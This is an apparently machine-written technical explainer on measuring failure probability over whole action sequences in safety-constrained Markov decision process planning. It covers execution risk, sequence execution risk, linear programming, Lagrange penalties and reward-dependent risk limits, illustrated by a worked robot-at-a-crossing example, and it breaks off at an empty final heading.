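# Failure probability of whole action sequences in safety-constrained planning

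## Why risk is measured over a whole run

Safety-constrained planning is the problem of choosing actions for an agent when the results are uncertain and some of them are unacceptable. The agent may be a robot, a spacecraft, the controller of a chemical plant or a computer program. It collects reward for doing its job, and its designer also limits how likely it may be to fail. That limit can apply to a single action, a sequence of actions, or a policy, which is a rule that picks each action based on what has happened so far. The failure probabilities of these three can differ greatly, and a limit on one may do little to control the others.

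In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) considered a chemical plant whose yield is the reward, but which may explode if temperature or pressure gets too high. They preferred to maximize the yield while keeping the probability of an explosion under a threshold chosen in advance. A designer could instead set no limit and give failure a large negative reward, but they thought it inappropriate to combine the yield and the harm from an explosion in one figure, especially where lives are at stake. In practice, a penalty also leaves the actual probability of an explosion unknown.

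### The model

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, and, for every state and action, a probability for each possible next state. These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is the Markov property. For example, a robot in a doorway has the same transition probabilities whichever corridor it came from. If the corridor does matter, the modeller must include it in the state.

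*Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) divides states into safe states, which satisfy the mission's constraints, and failure states, which violate them. The agent starts in a safe state and takes a fixed number of actions n, the planning horizon. The history h is the sequence of states and actions so far, and a safe history is one with no failure states. A policy π maps each history to an action. The paper also introduced sequence execution risk, a score for single histories.

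Many policies depend only on the current state, but Ayton and Williams let theirs depend on the whole history. Their motivating case is an underwater vehicle exploring the oceans of Europa, one of Jupiter's moons. The vehicle's uncertainty about its own position typically grows with time, so its chance of hitting an obstacle depends on which places it has visited and in what order.

The basic measure of danger is the immediate risk r(s,a), the probability that taking action a in safe state s leads directly to a failure state.

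### Small risks over many steps

Suppose every action an agent takes has an immediate risk of failure r = 0.001. The agent must survive every step to finish a run of n steps, so it fails during the run with probability 1 − (1 − r)^n. That is about 1% over 10 steps, 9.5% over 100 steps, and 63% over 1,000 steps. A rule forbidding any action with a risk above 0.001 would still allow all three runs.

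The formula does not require the steps to be independent. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model agents that overlook safety instructions given many turns earlier, states it as a bound. If the chance of failing at the next step is at least ε after every safe history, then the agent fails within n steps with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. Earlier steps may influence later ones in any way, as long as the chance of surviving each further step stays at or below 1 − ε, because these conditional chances multiply.

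If such a run never stops, failure is certain. Shen and colleagues prove this for shrinking risks too, as long as the lower bounds on them add up to infinity. If the risks shrink fast enough, the agent may never fail, even though every risk is above zero. For example, if the immediate risk starts at 0.01 and halves at every step, the risks add up to 0.02, so the agent has at least a 98% chance of never failing.

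A per-step rule might work if it were strict enough, and Wang and Gros (2021) worked out how strict in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*. They distinguish the stage-wise probability of safety, which is the probability of being within the constraints at one moment, from the mission-wide probability of being within them at every moment. For a car, a stage-wise limit restricts the chance of a collision at each instant, while a mission-wide limit restricts it over the whole drive. They call the mission-wide limit "arguably more meaningful" but concede that it is harder to work with because it involves probabilities over entire trajectories.

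The conversion from mission-wide to per-step safety uses the fact that the probability of at least one violation is never more than the sum of the probabilities of violation at each step. Guaranteeing mission-wide safety S over N steps this way requires a per-step safety level of at least (N − 1)/N + S/N. With S = 0.95 and N = 1,000, that level is 0.99995, which permits a risk of one in 20,000 per step. As N grows, the level approaches 1, so the designer has to require near-perfect safety at every step even when a 5% chance of failure overall is acceptable.

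Some of that strictness is unnecessary, because violations tend to occur together. Suppose a car has a 5% chance of leaving the depot with a misaligned sensor. If the sensor is misaligned, the car is over the lane line at all 1,000 moments of the drive; otherwise, it never is. The probability of a violation is 0.05 at each moment and 0.05 over the whole drive, but adding the probabilities for all the moments gives 50, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. Wang and Gros attribute the conservatism to ignoring this correlation over time. They note that tighter bounds exist, but think it is difficult to get from stage-wise limits to a mission-wide one without being too cautious.

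### A robot at a crossing

A small example shows how the risks of an action, a sequence and a policy differ. A robot takes two actions. The first is "cross", which has an immediate risk of 0.02. If the robot survives, it reaches one of two states, "clear" or "narrow", each of which has an overall probability of 0.49 from the start. In clear, it must "go". In narrow, it can "squeeze" through for a higher reward or "wait" for a lower one.

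| State | Action | Immediate risk | If the robot survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | cross | 0.02 | clear (0.49) or narrow (0.49) |
| clear | go | 0.01 | the run ends safely |
| narrow | squeeze | 0.10 | the run ends safely, higher reward |
| narrow | wait | 0 | the run ends safely, lower reward |

There are only two deterministic policies, since the robot has only one real decision. Under the squeezing policy it can fail while crossing, or reach clear and fail there, or reach narrow and fail there. These events exclude one another, so their probabilities add:

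0.02 + 0.49 × 0.01 + 0.49 × 0.10 = 0.0739.

Under the waiting policy the last term vanishes:

0.02 + 0.49 × 0.01 + 0.49 × 0 = 0.0249.

Adding up the probabilities of the runs that end safely gives the same answer. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a process driven by chance alone. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of a path through such a chain as the product of the transition probabilities along it. Under the squeezing policy, the safe path through clear has probability 0.49 × 0.99 = 0.4851, and the safe path through narrow has probability 0.49 × 0.90 = 0.441. Their sum is 0.9261, which equals 1 − 0.0739.

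The sequence failure probability of a fixed history is one minus the product of the survival chances along it. For the history in which the robot crosses, arrives in narrow, and squeezes, it is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.118. For crossing and then going from clear it is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.0298, and for crossing and then waiting in narrow it is 0.02. None of these calculations includes the 0.49 chance of landing in clear or the equal chance of landing in narrow. Ayton and Williams explain the quantity by picturing a cut-down MDP in which only the actions in the history are available, and every action either fails, with its original risk, or leads to the next state in the history. So 0.118 measures the risk of this particular series of moves, supposing that the world keeps presenting these particular states, and is narrower in scope than 0.0739.

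Even for a single action, "risk" can mean more than one thing. Crossing has an immediate risk of 0.02. Rieder and colleagues define an action's risk over the next h steps, which includes the danger that remains afterwards even if the agent acts as safely as it can. With h = 2, crossing has a risk of 0.0249 by this definition, because a robot that has crossed may still land in the clear state and have to go.

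Now suppose the designer accepts a failure probability of up to 0.08 for the run. The squeezing policy meets this limit, at 0.0739, because the squeeze comes up only about half the time. But squeezing has an immediate risk of 0.10, and the sequence that contains it has a failure probability of 0.118. A planner that applied the 0.08 limit to every action, or to every sequence, would forbid the squeeze and give up the higher reward unnecessarily. Per-step limits can therefore be too strict, as they are here, or too lax, as when they allow a 1,000-step run that will probably fail.

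Whether squeezing is acceptable also depends on what happens in a state the robot never visits on that run. If going from clear had a risk of 0.05 instead of 0.01, the squeezing policy would fail with probability 0.02 + 0.0245 + 0.049 = 0.0935 and break the limit, even though the narrow passage had not changed. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, describe the general problem that a limit on failure probability applies to the whole tree of possible outcomes, while anyone watching the agent sees only one path through it. Past actions matter too. In one of their examples, with a limit of 0.1, an agent can reach the same state by either of two actions, and a risky next move is acceptable after only one of them. A check based only on the current state and the proposed action cannot distinguish these cases.

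### When failure does not end the run

The sums for the robot rely on the assumption that failure ends the run. A robot that crashes while crossing never gets to squeeze, so no run can fail twice.

The assumption also makes failure probability easy to handle mathematically. Geibel and Wysotzki treat error states as terminal and charge a cost of 1 when a run ends in one and 0 otherwise, so the average total cost of a run equals the probability of failure. They can therefore treat risk as a second value function, alongside the one for reward, and estimate it with similar methods.

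If the agent can enter a failure state, leave it and carry on, the total cost becomes a count of violations, and its expected value no longer equals the probability of failure. The probability of ever being in an unsafe state is still at most the expected number of visits to unsafe states. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show how planners use this inequality to limit the probability by limiting the expected count. However, the two measures can rank policies differently. Suppose one drone strays into forbidden airspace on 1% of its flights and stays there for 20 steps each time, while another strays on 10% of its flights but leaves after one step. Their expected counts are 0.2 and 0.1, so the second drone looks safer by that measure, although it is ten times as likely to enter forbidden airspace on a given flight.

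Robotics researchers still have to choose between limiting expected cumulative cost and limiting the probability that a run becomes unsafe at any point. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) extended a method built for expected-cost limits so that it could also require the whole trajectory to stay safe with probability at least 1 − δ. They trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone. They note that a suitably chosen cost can guarantee the whole-run requirement, but that the two formulations are not equivalent.

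If failure does not end the run, a yes/no variable can be added to the state to record whether the agent has ever entered the unsafe set, as Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) note in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*. The failure probability is then the probability that this variable is "yes" at the end. This makes the state space larger, and someone still has to decide how the agent should behave after it has failed. Ayton and Williams say in a footnote that they assume failure is terminal to avoid discussing that behavior, although the assumption is not strictly necessary.

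How a planner values failed runs matters even when failure is final. Schmid and colleagues accept trading a few harmless violations for lower bills, such as letting a building reach 26 °C on a summer day when it should be at 23 °C, but an aircraft should not save fuel by crashing. Yet a planner that minimizes average cost over all runs will choose to fail when failing lowers that average and the risk limit allows it. In their smallest example, the agent can take an action that has no cost and always fails, or one that has a cost of 1 and stays safe half the time, and the designer requires safety with probability 0.25. The lowest-cost policy picks each action with probability 0.5, so it chooses certain failure on half of all runs. Schmid and colleagues propose counting only the cost of safe runs, which cut the average cost of successful runs from 21.8 to 19.7 in a simulated delivery task.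 The robot at the crossing has no incentive to crash as long as its rewards are positive, since a crash forfeits the rewards it had yet to earn.

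## Planning under a limit on a policy's failure probability

To keep a policy within a limit, a planner needs to know the remaining risk of failure at each point in a run. The usual measure is execution risk (er), the probability that the policy enters a failure state at some later step, given the history so far. Ayton and Williams took this measure from a 2016 paper by Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, in which the agent cannot observe its state directly. In an ordinary MDP, the agent observes its state and knows whether it has already failed, so execution risk only has to cover safe histories.

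Execution risk leaves out dangers that the agent has already survived. A robot that is in the narrow passage and about to squeeze through has an execution risk of 0.10. The failure probability of the whole sequence is 0.118 because it also includes the risk of the crossing, which the robot has already survived.

An agent can fail at the next step, or survive that step and fail later. So for a safe history h that ends in state s, under a policy that now takes action a,

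er(h) = r(s,a) + Σ p(s′) · er(h′).

The sum covers the safe next states s′, where p(s′) is the probability that a leads to s′, and h′ is the history extended by a and s′. When no actions remain, er is 0, so a planner can start at the end of the run and work backwards. Under the squeezing policy, er is 0.01 in clear and 0.10 in narrow, and the formula again gives 0.0739 at the start.

The probabilities p(s′) add up to 1 − r(s,a) because the remaining probability is that of failure. A robot that survives the crossing has a 50% chance of being in narrow, but the formula needs the probability that it both survives and ends up there, which is 0.49. Mistakenly using 0.5 gives 0.075, which is too high because it includes moves by robots that have already crashed.

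### The chance constraint

The chance-constrained problem is to find the policy π with the highest expected total reward, subject to

er(s0,π) ≤ Δ,

where s0 is the starting state. Ayton and Williams solve a more general version in which Δ may rise with the policy's expected reward.

Let Δ be 0.05 for the robot. Suppose a successful squeeze earns 10 and waiting earns 4. A squeeze succeeds 90% of the time, so it earns 9 on average. The reward from the clear route is the same under every policy, so we leave it out of the comparisons below.

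Without a limit, a planner can work backwards through the states, choosing in each one the action with the highest expected reward from there on. In the state narrow, that action is squeezing, which raises the whole policy's failure probability to 0.0739, above the 0.05 limit. Applying the limit inside narrow is again too strict, because the robot would always wait, at a risk of 0.0249, leaving about half of the allowance unused.

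A policy can take more risk on one branch if it takes less on another. If engineers made the clear route perfectly safe, the policy's failure probability would drop by 0.0049, which would allow the robot to squeeze on another 10% of its visits to narrow.

This coupling can cause a planner that stops early to accept a policy that exceeds the limit. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a limit of 2/3. Chance sends the agent to one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, an attractive action leads to failure half the time, which adds 1/4 to the overall risk. A search that has explored only this state and assumes the second carries no risk will accept the action, because 1/4 is below the limit. But the second state always leads to failure, which adds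 another 1/2, so the true risk is 3/4.

### Linear programming

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a limit on the expected total of some cost. Geibel and Wysotzki assign a cost of 1 to each failed run, so the expected cost equals the probability of failure. The chance constraint then becomes a limit on expected cost, and existing methods for constrained MDPs apply directly.

One method is linear programming, which finds the best value of a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. A policy's risk is not a weighted sum of its action probabilities, because the chance of reaching a state depends on earlier choices, so the probabilities multiply. Using the occupation measure x(s,a), the expected number of times per run that the agent is in state s and takes action a, avoids this problem. Schmalz and Trevizan, in *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest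 Path Problems*, describe it as a flow through pipes. One unit enters at the start, and whatever flows into a state must flow out through the available actions, until it reaches a goal. In the robot's case, some of the flow also ends in failure.

In these variables, reward and risk are both weighted sums:

expected reward = Σ x(s,a) · R(s,a)

er(s0) = Σ x(s,a) · r(s,a),

where R(s,a) is the average reward for taking a in s. The robot always crosses once, so x(start, cross) = 1 and x(clear, go) = 0.49. The flow into narrow splits between squeezing and waiting, so those two add up to 0.49. The limit becomes

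0.02 + 0.01 × 0.49 + 0.10 × x(narrow, squeeze) ≤ 0.05,

which allows x(narrow, squeeze) to be at most 0.251. Squeezing earns more than waiting, so the program uses all of that and gives waiting the remaining 0.239. Dividing by 0.49 turns the flow back into a policy: in narrow, squeeze with probability 0.51 and otherwise wait. This policy fails with probability exactly 0.05. The narrow branch contributes 3.2 to its expected reward, compared with 1.96 for always waiting and 4.41 for always squeezing.

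Computers can solve such programs in time that grows polynomially with the number of states and actions. For Ayton and Williams, that number is the obstacle, because every reward and risk must be known before solving can start. If the whole history matters, as it does for their underwater vehicle, each history counts as a separate state.

The optimal policy may have to randomize, but not much. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* proves that, for long-run average rewards, a planner with K constraints never needs to randomize in more than K states. *Constrained Markov decision-models with weighted discounted rewards* gives a similar bound on the number of extra actions that randomization adds when rewards are discounted. With one constraint, it is typically enough to randomize between two actions in a single state.

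The coin toss could even happen before the run begins. In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) show that an optimal policy can always be a random choice between at most two deterministic ones. The robot would commit to squeezing on 51% of runs, with a failure probability of 0.0739 on each, and to waiting on the rest. The limit of 0.05 would then hold only on average over the toss, which might not satisfy a designer who knew the result.

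### Policies without a coin toss

Schmalz and Trevizan give reasons for requiring a deterministic policy. Several agents are hard to coordinate if each one randomizes its actions, aviation rules may forbid randomized actions, and in medicine they can raise ethical problems. Ayton and Williams add that mission planners find deterministic policies easier to interpret and repeat.

Schmalz and Trevizan also give a toy example in which a randomized policy satisfies the constraints only on average. A traveler can move slowly, using 1 unit of money, 1 of fuel and 7 of time, or fast, using 5, 9 and 2. The aim is to spend as little money as possible within limits of 5 units of fuel and 5 of time. The best policy moves slowly with probability 0.6 and fast with probability 0.4, which uses 2.6 units of money, 4.2 of fuel and 5 of time on average. But every slow trip exceeds the time limit, and every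 fast trip exceeds the fuel limit. A medium speed uses 7 units of money, 5 of fuel and 4 of time, so it respects both limits on every trip but is much more expensive.

With Δ = 0.05, a deterministic policy has to make the robot wait, so the narrow branch's contribution drops from 3.2 to 1.96. Chatterjee and colleagues note that the loss from ruling out randomization can be arbitrarily large. Here, the deterministic policy would still have to wait if a successful squeeze had a reward of one million, even with a limit of 0.07, under which a randomized policy could squeeze 92% of the time.

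Deterministic policies are also harder to find. *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs* (Dolgov and Durfee, 2005) uses mixed-integer programming, which restricts some variables to whole numbers. The method adds a variable y(s,a) for each state and action, which must be 0 or 1 and can be 1 for at most one action per state. It also requires x(s,a) ≤ M · y(s,a) for some large constant M, so flow can pass only through the chosen action. For the robot, x(narrow, squeeze) must then be either 0 or 0.49, and only 0 meets the limit.

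The general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Schmalz and Trevizan point out that M is also hard to choose. If M is too small, it can exclude the best policy or make a solvable problem look impossible. If it is too large, rounding errors can allow a small flow through actions that should have none. When the agent can't return to a state, M = 1 is enough. With loops, they prove that M never needs to exceed 1/p raised to the number of non-goal states, where p is the smallest positive transition probability, and that some problems need an M that large. With p = 0.1 and 20 non-goal states, the bound is 10^20. They propose ways to find a smaller M, and also a type of constraint, available in standard solvers, that doesn't need M.

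Alyassi and Khonji (2023) applied the flow idea to self-driving cars, which must choose maneuvers without knowing what other drivers will do, in *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path*. Earlier methods for chance constraints often searched a tree of histories, which grows exponentially with the planning horizon. Alyassi and Khonji use one set of variables for each state and time step, however many routes lead there, so the size of their program grows only polynomially. They multiply each transition probability by the chance of surviving the current state. The resulting flow is the probability of having arrived safely, and they prove that execution risk is a linear function of it.

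Finding the best deterministic policy is still NP-hard in this form. A faster method lets the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values, solves the easier problem, and then picks one action per state at random, in proportion to those values. It repeats the random choice until the policy meets the limit. For the robot, some attempts might pick squeezing, which gives a failure probability of 0.0739. This exceeds the limit, so the method would choose again.

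Their method also covers failures that can't be detected from any single state, such as using more than a set amount of fuel over a run. The state must then include the total so far. The number of possible totals can grow exponentially. Rounding them keeps the number manageable, but the total may then exceed the budget by a small chosen fraction. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) studies such limits when the transition probabilities are unknown. Its policies, too, may depend on the trajectory so far as well as the current state.

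### Putting a price on failure

Another approach is to pick a penalty weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximize expected reward minus λ times the failure probability. With λ fixed, the problem is an ordinary MDP again, and the planner can choose the best action state by state. Raising λ never leads to a riskier policy, so the planner can search for the smallest λ at which the policy meets the limit.

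In the narrow case, squeezing scores 9 − 0.10λ and waiting scores 4, so the robot should squeeze when λ is below 50 and wait when it is above 50. As λ rises past 50, the policy's risk drops from 0.0739 to 0.0249, and no value of λ makes a policy with a risk of 0.05 uniquely optimal.

*Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) simulates a landing on real Martian terrain. The lander corrects its aim three times, each time with some random error, and the planner minimizes the expected distance a rover must then drive to visit several science targets. With failure probability limited to 1%, the best plan aims near a target labeled D, with a risk of 0.990% and an expected drive of 637.81 meters. With a limit of 0.1%, the plan moves to target E, where there are fewer obstacles. The expected drive lengthens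 to 644.82 meters, but the risk falls to 0.016%, less than a sixth of the limit. No penalty on failure gave a risk close to 0.1%, because the best aim jumps from one target to the other at a penalty of about 800.

Their method handled large problems. It took about three minutes on average to find a policy for terrain with four million states at each stage.

The 2023 paper by Schmid and colleagues fills the gap with a coin toss between the policies on either side of the jump. The probability of using the safer policy is

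(required safety − safety of the riskier policy) / (safety of the safer policy − safety of the riskier policy).

The robot's chance of waiting is (0.95 − 0.9261) / (0.9751 − 0.9261) = 0.49, the same as linear programming gave. The method searches for the penalty by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in, and each step also halves the bound on how far the result falls short of the optimum.

Schmid and colleagues show that a deterministic policy, with no coin toss, is optimal if the curve of lowest cost against required safety is strictly convex. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, treat runs with no fixed end. They add information to the state so that the limit on failure probability becomes a limit on a sum of costs, and prove that their penalty-adjusting algorithm converges to an optimal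 deterministic policy on the enlarged state.

### Why a fixed penalty is not enough

A fixed λ is a penalty for failure, and the designer cannot tell from the penalty alone how likely the policy is to fail. Ayton and Williams add that the right penalty M depends on the rewards, so the designer may have to solve the problem many times with different values of M.

Sometimes no value works, as in Ayton and Williams's example, where an agent chooses one of three actions and the permitted risk is Δ(x) = 0.004x, where x is the expected reward. The figures below are illustrative, but they produce the same behavior as the original ones.

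| Action | Expected reward | Risk | Permitted risk | Score, M = 100 | Score, M = 125 | Score, M = 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 10 | 0 | 0.04 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| a2 | 16 | 0.06 | 0.064 | 10 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| a3 | 30 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 14 | 10 | 7.6 |

Action a3 is too risky, so the best permitted action is a2. But no penalty M gives a2 the highest score. When M is below 125, a3 scores highest, and when M is above 125, a1 does. At exactly 125, a1 and a3 tie, and a2 scores lower than both. If M is small enough for a2 to beat a1, a3 beats them both.

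This happens because a2 is worse than a mixture of the other two actions. Choosing a3 with probability 0.375 and a1 otherwise has the same risk as a2, 0.06, but an expected reward of 17.5. An agent that may randomize can do better still by choosing a1 and a3 with equal probability, for an expected reward of 20 and a risk of 0.08, the most the limit permits. The problem therefore matters most when the policy must be deterministic. Even with randomization, the penalty only produces a tie between a1 and a3, so the planner still needs the constraint to decide how often to choose each.

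### Any violation or every violation

The method of Ono and colleagues limits the expected number of violations, which is a sum over steps, instead of the probability of at least one violation. As with the two drones, a policy with fewer expected violations can be more likely to fail.

Raising the penalty for each unsafe step does not always lead a planner to the policy that is less likely to fail. Schmid and colleagues compare two policies that do equally well on the task objective over three steps. One has a 10% chance of becoming unsafe at the first step and staying unsafe, and the other has a 20% chance of being unsafe at the last step only. With a penalty of λ per unsafe step, their expected penalties are 0.3λ and 0.2λ, so the second policy scores better for every positive λ, although it is twice as likely to fail.

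Schmid and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty on a simulated fishery. The goal was to catch as much as possible over 100 periods while keeping at least a 75% chance that the stock never fell below 13 units, a level from which it almost never recovered. When only the first violation was penalized, the best policy was to fish harder early on and take whatever remained once a collapse was likely, which yielded 130.13 units. Penalizing every period below the level made it best to protect the stock until near the end and then crash it, for a catch of 121.69 units. Schmid and colleagues say that policies of this kind may be "controversial" in many applications.

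When the permitted risk is small, limiting the expected number of violations instead of the failure probability may worsen the policy only slightly. In a path-planning test by Ono and colleagues, a 1% limit led to a policy with 0.95 expected violations per hundred runs, and it failed in 0.81% of simulations. With a 10% limit, the policy had 8.70 expected violations per hundred runs and failed in 8.05% of simulations. Ono and colleagues' method did much worse in a navigation task where Schmid and colleagues made the lowest-cost states unsafe and required only a 60% probability of staying safe. Its policy had a cost of 5822, compared with 4122 for the policy that limited the failure probability directly.

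## How sequence execution risk scores a safe history

When a planner must limit a policy's failure probability, it can't judge one branch without knowing the risks on all the others. Ayton and Williams avoid this problem by giving each history a score that the planner can compute without knowing how the policy acts elsewhere. If every history that the policy can produce has a low enough score, the whole policy meets its limit.

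The score is sequence execution risk (ser). Let P(h) be the product of the survival chances along a history h:

P(h) = ∏(1 − r(s_i,a_i)).

The sequence failure probability is then 1 − P(h). For a safe history,

ser(h) = (1 − P(h)) / P(h),

and for a history that contains a failure, ser(h) = 0.

The formula gives the odds of failure, which are the probability of failure divided by the probability of success. A sequence with a failure probability of 0.2 has odds of one to four, so its ser is 0.25. When the risk is small, ser is close to the failure probability. For example, a failure probability of 0.01 gives a ser of 0.0101. The difference grows with the risk, so a failure probability of 0.5 gives a ser of 1, and 0.9 gives 9. Because it can exceed 1, ser is not a probability.

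Since 1 + ser(h) = 1/P(h), a planner can update the score by dividing 1 + ser(h) by the survival chance of each new action. Crossing and then squeezing gives 1 + ser(h) = 1/0.98/0.90 = 1.1338, so ser(h) is 0.1338.

The numerator, 1 − P(h), is the failure probability in the cut-down MDP described earlier. For the history with the squeeze, the 0.49 chance of reaching clear moves to narrow, so crossing leads to narrow with probability 0.98. The only possible policy then fails with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.118.

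### Sharing out the failed runs

To see why Ayton and Williams divide by P(h), imagine 10,000 runs of the squeezing policy in which each outcome occurs exactly in proportion to its probability. The robot crashes during the crossing in 200 runs. It reaches clear in 4,900 runs and crashes there in 49 of them, and it reaches narrow in the other 4,900 and crashes there in 490. In total, 4,851 runs pass safely through clear, 4,410 pass safely through narrow, and 739 fail.

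We assign the 49 crashes in clear to the safe runs through clear, and the 490 in narrow to the safe runs through narrow. The 200 robots that crashed while crossing never reached either state, but the survivors split evenly between the two, so we assign 100 of these crashes to each route. This gives 149 failures for the clear route and 590 for the narrow route. Dividing by the number of safe runs on each route gives 149/4,851 = 0.0307 and 590/4,410 = 0.1338, which are the ser values of the two safe histories.

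Adding up these shares over all the safe runs has to give back the 739 failures. So the average ser over all runs, with failed runs counting as 0, is the policy's failure probability:

| History | Probability p | 1 − P | ser | p × (1 − P) | p × ser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cross, clear, go | 0.4851 | 0.0298 | 0.0307 | 0.0145 | 0.0149 |
| cross, narrow, squeeze | 0.4410 | 0.1180 | 0.1338 | 0.0520 | 0.0590 |
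| all failed histories | 0.0739 | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| total | 1 | | | 0.0665 | 0.0739 |

Averaging the plain sequence failure probabilities with the same weights gives only 0.0665. One reason is that the failed runs are missing, so the weights of the safe histories add to 0.9261. Scaling these weights to add to 1, which conditions on the whole run being safe, raises the average to 0.0718. This is still too low because more robots fail in narrow than in clear. The clear route therefore makes up 52.4% of the safe runs, although a robot that gets through the crossing safely is equally likely to take either route.

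The weights that work are p(h)/P(h). Here they are 0.4851/0.9702 and 0.441/0.882, which both equal 0.5, and

0.5 × 0.0298 + 0.5 × 0.118 = 0.0739.

The chance of failure along the way reduces the probability of each safe history, and dividing by P(h) undoes that reduction. The correction is largest for the most dangerous histories because their probability was reduced the most.

Sampling-based planners use a similar correction, called importance sampling, which draws samples from one distribution and reweights them to represent another. In *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2022) consider robots that can't observe their own state directly. They point out that expected reward averages over all the observations a robot might receive, while the usual chance constraint averages only over those that follow a safe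 state. Sampling the two sets separately would require two search trees, so they build one and weight each sampled observation by the ratio of its two probabilities when they check the constraint. For ser, the corresponding ratio is 1/P(h).

### Why the average equals execution risk

The proof by Ayton and Williams has two steps. The first is a lemma showing that the weights p(h)/P(h) add up to 1 over all the safe histories that a policy can produce:

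Σ p(h)/P(h) = 1.

The proof works backward from the last action of a run. The probabilities of that action's safe outcomes add up to 1 − r, where r is its immediate risk, so dividing each by 1 − r makes them add up to 1. One action earlier, p(h)/P(h) for each history is p(s′)/(1 − r) times the same kind of ratio for the rest of the history, where s′ is the outcome of this earlier action and r is now its immediate risk. For any given s′, the ratios for the rest add up to 1, as just shown, so the total is the sum of p(s′)/(1 − r) over the safe outcomes s′, which is again 1. Repeating this step back to the start of the run proves the lemma.

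Each factor p(s′)/(1 − r) is the chance of reaching s′ given that the robot survives that one action. The weights are therefore the probabilities the histories would have if no action ever failed and each action's safe outcomes kept their relative probabilities.

The second lemma is that execution risk equals the average ser of the histories that may follow. Both quantities can be split into the risk of the next action and the risk of everything after it. For execution risk, this is the formula from the previous section. For a safe history,

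ser(h) = r/P(h) + ser(rest of h),

where r is the immediate risk of the first action and the rest of h starts at the next state. For the squeeze history, that is 0.02/0.882 + 0.10/0.90 = 0.0227 + 0.1111 = 0.1338.

When no actions remain, execution risk and ser are both 0, so the lemma holds. Suppose it holds from the next state onward. Then

er = r + Σ p(h) · ser(rest of h),

where the sum covers the safe histories. Because the weights p(h)/P(h) add up to 1, the single r can be replaced by the sum of p(h) · r/P(h). So

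er = Σ p(h) · [r/P(h) + ser(rest of h)] = Σ p(h) · ser(h),

which is the average ser, since failed histories contribute nothing. At the crossing, this replacement splits the risk of 0.02 into 0.01 for each route, just as the 200 crashes split into 100 and 100.

The first lemma also gives a shorter proof. Since ser(h) = 1/P(h) − 1, the sum of p(h) · ser(h) is the sum of p(h)/P(h) minus the sum of p(h). The first sum is 1 and the second is the probability of a safe run, so the difference is the probability of failure.

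Both proofs divide by 1 − r, so every action the policy takes must have some chance of survival. Suppose the robot's only action in narrow always failed. No safe history would pass through narrow, so the average ser would be 0.0149, from the clear route alone, while the true failure probability would be 0.5149. Ayton and Williams don't state this condition, but a planner can satisfy it by deleting every action with an immediate risk of 1 before planning. The average remains correct for any immediate risk below 1. If the action in narrow failed 99% of the time, the safe history through narrow would have a ser of about 101 and a probability of 0.0049, and would contribute the correct 0.495 to the average.

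### Limits that rise with reward

In most chance-constrained problems, the designer picks one permitted failure probability in advance. In *Solving Stochastic Orienteering Problems with Chance Constraints Using Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Carpin (2024) plans routes for robots with limited energy, such as one that measures soil moisture in a vineyard. The user sets the acceptable probability that the robot runs out of energy before it reaches its destination, and Carpin expects risk-tolerant users to set it higher in return for larger rewards. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* likewise gives each constraint a fixed allowed probability of violation.

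A fixed limit can be awkward when nobody knows beforehand what rewards are available. Ayton and Williams describe this problem for their underwater vehicle. With a low limit, it stays far from obstacles even if the most interesting samples are next to them, but with a high limit, it goes close to obstacles for samples worth only slightly more.

Ayton and Williams replace the fixed limit with a risk bounding function Δ(x), the highest acceptable failure probability for a policy with expected reward x. The function must never decrease, so a policy with a higher expected reward may take at least as much risk. It must also be concave, so each additional unit of expected reward raises the limit by no more than the one before. They argue that this matches how mission designers think, since few would accept a much greater chance of losing the vehicle to slightly improve a mission that was already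 going to do well. A fixed limit satisfies both conditions, so the ordinary chance constraint is a special case.

The paper formally defines Δ for every real number and requires its values to lie between 0 and 1. The only concave functions that meet this requirement are constant, because any other concave function eventually falls below 0 in at least one direction. The paper's own examples, such as Δ(x) = 0.004x, satisfy the conditions over the range of rewards that the mission can produce, and the argument needs them to hold only over that range.

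The idea goes back to Ayton (2017), an MIT master's thesis on vehicles that search dangerous places for things like extreme forms of life in the deep ocean. In the thesis, a vehicle may take more risk when it expects to gain more information. With a fixed limit, a vehicle may pass up a valuable but risky opportunity to save its risk allowance for later, when the allowance may be less useful. Letting the limit rise with the reward led to more finds overall, since interesting phenomena are often in risky places. In *Measurement Maximizing Adaptive Sampling with Risk Bounding Functions*, Ayton, Williams and Camilli (2019) tested the approach with real seabed-depth data and simulated measurements. Their agent took dangerous actions only when the reward justified them, and its failure rate in simulation stayed within the bounds.

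### From single histories to the whole policy

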